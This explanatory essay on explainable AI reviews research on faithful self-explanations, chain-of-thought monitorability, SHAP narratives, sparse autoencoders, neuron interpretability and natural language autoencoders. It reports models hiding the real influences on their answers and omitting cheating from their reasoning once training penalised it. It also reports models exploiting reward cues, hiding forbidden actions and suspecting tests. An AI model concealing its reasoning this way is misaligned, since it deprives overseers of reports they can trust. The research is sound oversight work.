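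Even with more computing power, "Why did the model write this?" has no single answer until someone chooses a token, an alternative to it and the kind of source that counts. Likewise, an attribution score in the loan example meant nothing without a baseline. Randomness is a smaller obstacle than it appears, because a developer who saves the random numbers can reproduce any output exactly. Doing so would fully explain why "60" appeared in one run instead of "30", but it would be little use to an applicant who needs to know the deadline.

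## Explanations that models give of themselves

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary sentences. People explain themselves to one another in the same way, so this looks like the most human-centric explanation of all. But similar sentences can come from three quite different procedures:

- A chain of thought comes before the answer. A model deciding on the refused applicant's loan might write "30 − 20 − 6 = 4, which is below 15" and then "refuse". Each token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the decision.
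- An after-the-fact justification follows the answer. The model writes "refuse", someone asks why, and it adds "because the debt is high". That sentence cannot have affected the decision.
- A narrated attribution describes a different model. An ordinary credit model refuses the loan, a program computes scores of −8.5 for income and −13.5 for debt, and a language model turns them into "Your debt counted most against you."

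### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a language model's answer, but they can test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B." If the answer changes to B, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted option, and the explanations mention the hint in 30 of these cases, a raw rate of 30%. Models answer partly at random, so some of these answers would have changed without the hint. Suppose each question has four options, and another 20 answers moved to the two options that were neither hinted at nor originally chosen. Chance then moves about 10 answers to each option, so the hint caused only about 90 of the 100 changes. If all 30 mentions belong to those 90, the corrected rate is 33%, and the other 60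 explanations omitted the hint even though it had decided the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but when the researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, only one mentioned the cue. The rest presented the wrong answer as if the model had chosen it on its merits.

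Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

One test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. A mention is weak evidence that the rest of the explanation is faithful, because the test checks only the planted cause. The test also requires a model that hints can sway. If a hint changes only three answers in a thousand, there are very few cases in which to check for a mention. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect models' susceptibility to hints to disappear as they improve.

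### Editing the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought but not the question. In the loan example, a researcher could replace "= 4" with "= 16" and let the model continue. If the decision changes to "approve", it depended on the written number. If the decision stays the same, the model may have computed the score without using the text, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction.

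In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic edited models' chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes, or replacing them with meaningless filler. The models' answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tests the justifications that models give after answering by checking them against the models' later answers. Editing the justifications would show nothing, because the original answers already exist. In one test, a model that has labelled a review "positive" is asked to rewrite it so that the label would be "negative". The same model then labels the rewritten review in a fresh session. If it still answers "positive", its counterfactual explanation was wrong. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset,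 so success on one task is no reason to trust a model's explanations on another.

Asking a model for reasons can affect its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking for them sometimes lowers accuracy, and notes that both answers and explanations can vary from run to run. A single answer and its explanation are therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model's explanations usually are.

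### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test explanations by their consequences. If a model's stated reasons are faithful, they should help an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The researchers gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted the answer to a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

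gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The gains for all 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, explaining that it would avoid active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from the first explanation alone, which gave a reasonable moral principle.

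*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied a similar test to all three kinds of text. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how much each explanation of the first answer improved GPT-5 mini's predictions.

| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
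| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| After-the-fact justification | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |

The chain of thought improved predictions the most by a wide margin, but not all of its gain reflects knowledge of the model that wrote it. Chains from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2. Much of their value therefore came from working through the passage, which would help anyone predict a competent reader's answers. The bottom row shows that fluent wording does not guarantee a useful explanation, since quoting the influential sentence helped far more than having a language model polish the attribution.

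Mayne and colleagues controlled for this kind of general help by comparing each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This is better evidence that the explanations carry information about the particular model, but it still concerns outputs, and two models can give the same outputs even if they work differently inside.

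### Reasoning that a model does not need to write

A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it. If a problem takes twenty steps and the network can perform only three between tokens, the other steps have to pass through the text. By late 2026, models can solve more problems without a chain of thought.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that help people follow what frontier models are doing have been weakening. One measure is the hardest mathematics a model can do without writing out its working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent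 models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for how much a chain of thought reveals, but expect the chains to become less informative as models improve. The refused applicant's score, for example, takes one line of arithmetic, so a current model could work it out without doing so in writing and still produce a tidy calculation that played no part in the decision.

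Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which the training process could reward or penalise the reasoning text as well as the result. The share of cheating solutions whose reasoning did not mention cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about as frequent. This was one small run, but it shows why a developer who trains a model to give honest-looking reasons may not get honest ones.

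Training can also make a model's chains of thought more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for chains of thought that are informative about its output. This made the chains more revealing in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and nobody had to judge which reasons sound good.

Most users never see a model's raw chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what vendors offered in May 2026, OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Summarizing the reasoning can introduce further errors into the explanation.

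### Narrating another model's scores

Meske and colleagues propose what they call Explanatory AI, which aims to show why a recommendation makes sense to its user. Such a system can explain medicine or lending without referring to any model's decision, or it can translate the results of a method such as SHAP into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists several systems that do the latter, though its title suggests they may not help people make decisions.

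The proposal by Meske and colleagues still requires faithfulness. It separates five easily confused qualities of an explanation: whether it makes sense to the user, matches its source, is factually true, agrees with professional knowledge, and supports a responsible decision. A system may leave out detail but may not give a reason that the source does not support. The source is the other model when the system translates that model's decision, and a body of knowledge about the subject when the system works alone.

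Narrated attributions have a major advantage over a model's account of itself because they can be checked against the original attribution scores. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction of effect and value from the narrative, and the system compares these with the SHAP results.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran checks like these on five language models. Each model wrote narratives for 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school places, using the three features with the largest SHAP scores. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the right direction for 98.6% of the features, while the two smallest did so for 71% and 76%.

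Most errors presented a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. In the promotion data, having one to five years' experience always helped, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because more experience sounds better. Twice as many women as men were in this experience range, so women received more false reasons, even when the prompt did not state anyone's sex.

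Other errors occurred when a student's top features gave the models nothing negative to cite. The experiment assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing, and for a third of these students, all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the models invented faults in such cases. Some students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

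Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one loan narrative in detail and found that it reversed the direction of three of the four factors given to the model. The model was very small, with 2.7 billion parameters, so the case is weak evidence about current systems. But the prompt had limited the model to those factors and told it how to describe them, and nobody would have known that these instructions had failed without checking the output.

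A capable narrator largely avoids these errors, but its explanations still have the limits of the attribution they describe. "Your debt counted most against you" accurately reports a score of −13.5 but omits the baseline it is measured against. If a suppressor variable has the largest score, an accurate narrator will mention it first.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence that people can misreport the reasons for their choices. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In this human version of the hint test, people were no better at reporting what influenced them than the models that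 Turpin and colleagues had biased with their prompts.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the reasons for their choices from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing the cause directly. In some of their experiments, outsiders who were only told about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the face they had rejected had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Researchers call this effect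 choice blindness.

Courts, patients and employers accept people's reasons despite all this, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a model. The usual reply is that people can be questioned and held to account. Questioning does help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, an interviewer guided participants back through how they had chosen, and the participants detected 80% of the swaps. A loan officer also has a reputation to protect, so one who says "I refuse anyone who owes more than $15,000" will come under pressure to treat the next applicant the same way.

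The part of this reply about questioning is weaker than it looks, because a lender can give a model the same application a thousand times, changing one fact each time, while a loan officer who has seen an application once cannot judge it afresh. The part about accountability is stronger. A model loses nothing by giving a false reason, and in a new session it has no record of the principle it stated to the last applicant. Somebody else has to answer for the decision, and *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines that accountability.

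The comparison with people also gives less support to models' explanations of themselves than its defenders want. A regulator who suspects a loan officer of discrimination compares decisions across applicants, or sends in pairs of testers who differ only in race, rather than settling the matter by asking the officer. Holding models to the human standard would mean testing them in the same way. A model used by many lenders can also repeat one false reason to far more people than any loan officer could.

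### Whether models can report on themselves

Like the people in the stockings experiment, a language model has in at least one case inferred its reasons from common beliefs. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path through the network estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

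*From Plausible to Actionable* considers it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found some evidence for a limited form of introspection. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first one's actual responses. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information that was not in the second model's training data. The advantage held for simple properties of short responses but not for harder tasks. Mayne and colleagues' result that models explain themselves better than outsiders do is consistent with this finding, though a model might also write more useful explanations simply because it interprets words in the same way each time.

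A more direct test is to plant an internal state in a model and ask the model about it. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported a concept when Lindsey had added nothing, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the result. But the model missed about four in five planted concepts, so one may be present even when the model reports nothing.

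Training can improve models' reports about their own decisions. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights for each option's features. The models saw only example choices, not the weights, but could afterwards state the weights with moderate accuracy. Further training on correct statements of the weights made their reports more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered. The researchers could check these reports because they had set the weights themselves. The correct weights are not known for a decision that a model learned to make in ordinary training, so checking its account requires evidence from inside the network.

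## Reading a language model's internal activity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of XAI that studies a language model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer for every token. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field's aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Shapley values cannot distinguish two programs that always give the same outputs, but a method that uses their internal computations might.

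Researchers can start with the neuron, a unit that produces one of these numbers. Reading a network would be easy if each neuron stood for a single concept, such as "rabbit" or "loan". Early researchers found some neurons with a single clear meaning, but also many that responded to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

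The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network can represent more internal features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three internal features:

| Internal feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 1 | 0 |
| "loan" | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| "Paris" | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose a text about rabbits produces the activations (1, 0). To measure how strongly a feature is present, multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and add the results. "Rabbit" gets 1, while "loan" and "Paris" get −0.5 each. If negative results count as zero, only "rabbit" remains, which is correct. But someone who sees only an activation of −0.5 on neuron 1 cannot tell whether the text is about a loan or Paris.

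This arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. If "rabbit" and "loan" are both present at full strength, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature measures only 0.5. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the activations are (0, 0). Most topics are absent from most texts, so such collisions are rare. They also cause smaller errors in a real network, because patterns across thousands of neurons can overlap much less than these three do.

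### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the internal features from the activations. Its encoder calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature in its dictionary, and its decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations h:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ and bᵢ determine when feature i switches on, dᵢ is the pattern it adds, and c is a constant. The dictionary is much larger than the layer it describes. Xie and Al-Moubayed used one with 32,768 internal features for a layer of GPT-2 Small that has 768 activations per token. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

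loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The other term penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The penalty is necessary because many combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the example with two neurons, "rabbit" at strength 1 gives (1, 0), but so does "rabbit" at strength 2 with "loan" and "Paris" at strength 1 each. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 for the single feature and 0.8 for the combination, so training favours the simpler description.

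The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of each feature. Reporting "rabbit" at 0.9 instead of 1 creates an error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty from 0.2 to 0.18, so the total falls to 0.19. Every feature is understated by 0.1, and any feature with a true strength below 0.1 is reported as zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that leave out more. Some newer designs avoid the penalty by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

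The information an autoencoder loses can be very important to the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Naming an internal feature and testing the name

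The features in the dictionary come without labels. To label one, a researcher collects the passages in which it was most active and looks for what they have in common. If those passages mention rabbits, hares and burrows, the label might be "rabbit". When there are tens of thousands of features, a language model usually does the labelling.

Such a label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1. One neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when that neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

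In a causal test, researchers change a feature and observe the model's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed set a feature's strength to zero or increased it, then put the rebuilt activations back into the model. They compared the output with that of an unedited reconstruction to avoid mistaking the autoencoder's errors for effects of the feature. If a feature is correctly labeled "rabbit", removing it should make the word "rabbit" less likely in a story about a rabbit, and strengthening it should make rabbits appear in other texts. In 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

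Researchers can also rank internal features with SHAP, but its rankings poorly predicted the effects of changing those features. Feature labels that haven't been causally tested deserve even less confidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

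### The renewed case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons of a classic image model on flaws in its design and on weak tools rather than on superposition. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader claim about neural networks a working hypothesis.

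Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the company Goodfire, tested the idea on a language model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several that mattered. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.

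Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They measured what a neuron adds to the output on a single occasion, so a neuron can contribute only one concept each time and still be active in very different texts, as the "John" neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

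Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token, allowing every model the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is more than anyone could follow in an explanation of one token.

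### Circuits and attribution graphs

Internal features show what a network represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. A circuit is the set of internal features and connections between them that performs a particular task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuits are difficult to trace through a sparse autoencoder because each feature usually combines a very large number of neurons. They instead used transcoders, which predict the output of a whole layer of neurons from its input using a few internal features.

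Anthropic built on this in 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a form of transcoder to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows the internal features that were active for one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The analysis went roughly as follows:

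1. They ran the prompt and recorded the active internal features. They labelled these from the texts in which each was most active, and grouped similar ones under names such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
2. They calculated each feature's contribution to later ones by multiplying its strength by the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has a strength of 3 and its connection to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
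3. They removed the features and connections that contributed little, and followed the remaining paths. "Dallas" activated "Texas", while "capital" activated "say a capital". Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" made "Austin" more likely.
4. They tested this reading by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the best evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step towards the answer. But the graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to have combined this reasoning with a memorised association.

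Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. In a companion paper, a small research model running on the substitute layers chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs record the differences between the substitute and the real model as unlabeled errors. They also take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the Dallas graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Understanding the graph for even a short prompt could take an expert hours.

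Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review such work and conclude that language models contain circuits for reasoning in several steps. They also think current methods are still far from explaining everything the models can do.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.

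Without initial training, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, each paired with the activations at the point where the text broke off. The verbalizer then wrote its own descriptions and received a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor reproduced the original activations from them. A penalty kept the descriptions from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

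The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on summaries reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Earlier translators learned from questions about activations that researchers could already answer. This method doesn't need known answers, so it can in principle report things nobody thought to ask about.

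Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* judges a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, because nobody can directly check what an activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This suggests that the verbalizer was not using its choice of words as a private code.

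They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

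The edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers.

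Other methods can confirm what a description suggests. In one test, researchers rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

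### Fluent text without support

The descriptions also contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split descriptions into claims and compare each with the text the studied model had read. For the four systems Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis and two other invented names.

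Some of the unsupported claims may be correct, though not the invented names. For example, a model's plan to end a line with "rabbit" does not appear in the text so far, so a judge who sees only that text could mark a true report of the plan as unsupported.

The same descriptions carried enough accurate information for another model, which saw only a description, to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both results are possible because training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, not for being true. Suppose a description of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty falsely says that the text mentions King Jungjong. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the false claim earns a reward.

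Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare the problem to chains of thought, where people also treat text that accompanies a process as a report on it.

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Training for reconstruction should therefore favour true claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over specific details, and to give more weight to claims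 that recur across several tokens.

A verbalizer's descriptions might also restate the nearby text and reflect little of what the model is computing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Copying doesn't easily explain this result, although a verbalizer might sometimes infer the word from the hints.

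Researchers have proposed two remedies for false descriptions. Lek and colleagues reward a description for narrowing the range of activations that could fit it, instead of for predicting a single one. This limited the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about that text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. People can also inspect the reconstructed text. However, the method recovers what a model has read, and investigators often want to know what it inferred or planned.

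### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it no longer focuses mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the former aim as breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. This has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

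One of Lindsey's reasons for reading a model's internal activity is that chains of thought are becoming less useful, with Claude Mythos 5.2 as the latest example. Investigators also need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the answer often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

Researchers have made more progress on translating activations into text than on finding complete explanations. Anthropic already uses these translation tools as a basis for monitoring its models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This is consistent with the evidence that the descriptions they produce can contain false claims. A description that mentions deception can give an investigator a reason to look further, but no description is enough to establish whether the model is deceptive, whether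 or not it mentions deception.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so they compared descriptions from tests with descriptions from ordinary use and found that the suspicion was mentioned more often in tests. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

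### Who can read the results

In form, these are some of the most human-centric explanations in XAI. They use concepts and whole sentences, and the couplet experiment gives a contrastive explanation of why the line ended in "rabbit" rather than "mouse". Unlike TCAV, they don't require a user to think of the concept in advance.

So far, though, the readers of these descriptions have mostly been researchers and other AI models. Lek and colleagues used a language model to judge whether descriptions were useful, supported and well written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave theirs to AI agents investigating a model with deliberately planted faults, and those agents found the cause more often than agents without the descriptions. Finding a planted fault is a stronger test than a satisfaction survey, but it doesn't show whether a loan officer or a doctor would rely on a model more appropriately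 after reading the same descriptions.

Readers without training may also be more easily misled. Researchers can compare a description with the original text, look for the same claim at neighbouring tokens, and test it experimentally. A loan applicant who read "the model is concerned about the applicant's 2019 bankruptcy" could notice that there was no bankruptcy, but could not tell whether the model had made the mistake or the verbalizer had invented it. For now, applicants are more likely to benefit indirectly, when a developer uses such a description to find and correct faulty training data.

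## Methods borrowed from neuroscience

The case for human-centric explanation includes the premise that brain science helps to explain models. It could help most directly by supplying methods. Neuroscientists also try to explain behaviour from the activity of many small units, and they have spent decades learning which conclusions such evidence supports. Their lessons apply even if networks do not resemble brains, because the same mistakes are possible with any system of many interacting parts.

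### Tuning, decoding and lesions

To measure a unit's tuning, a researcher varies one property of the stimulus and records how strongly the unit responds. A cell in the visual cortex might fire 40 times a second at a vertical bar, 20 times at a tilted one and 5 times at a horizontal one. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), early work on mechanistic interpretability applied this procedure to image networks and confirmed that some neurons were tuned to particular orientations and curves. A tuning curve shows which of the tested stimuli excite the unit. The standard mistake is to conclude that the unit's function is to detect the stimulus that excites it most. The neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars would look like a cat detector if researchers tested it only with animals.

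Decoding means training a classifier to predict something from recorded activity. Researchers who study neural networks call it probing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that it was common well before mechanistic interpretability. Suppose a probe uses the activations of a lender's network to predict whether an applicant owns a home, and it is right 90% of the time when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Home ownership may just correlate with income, and the later layers may not depend on it. The probe's weights don't show where the information is either, since a suppressor can get a large weight.

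A lesion study removes or silences part of the brain and records which abilities are lost. The equivalent in a neural network is ablation, which usually means setting a unit's activation to zero or to its average. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* ranks lesions above brain imaging because lesions can show that a part is necessary for an ability, whereas imaging shows only that the part is active while the ability is in use. But removing a part can disable an ability that the part doesn't itself produce, as cutting a lamp's cable puts out the light.

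In the 2014 essay *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown imagines a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that cannot display video all have damaged video cards, so the neuropsychologist concludes that the card is necessary for video. Similar findings follow for the hard disks and USB ports. The neuropsychologist ends up with a map of what each part is necessary for, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

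### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists can rarely check such conclusions, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which add them.

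Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors exactly. They used three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and ran each for ten seconds with no player. For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
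| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual reasoning, the last row would include some "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

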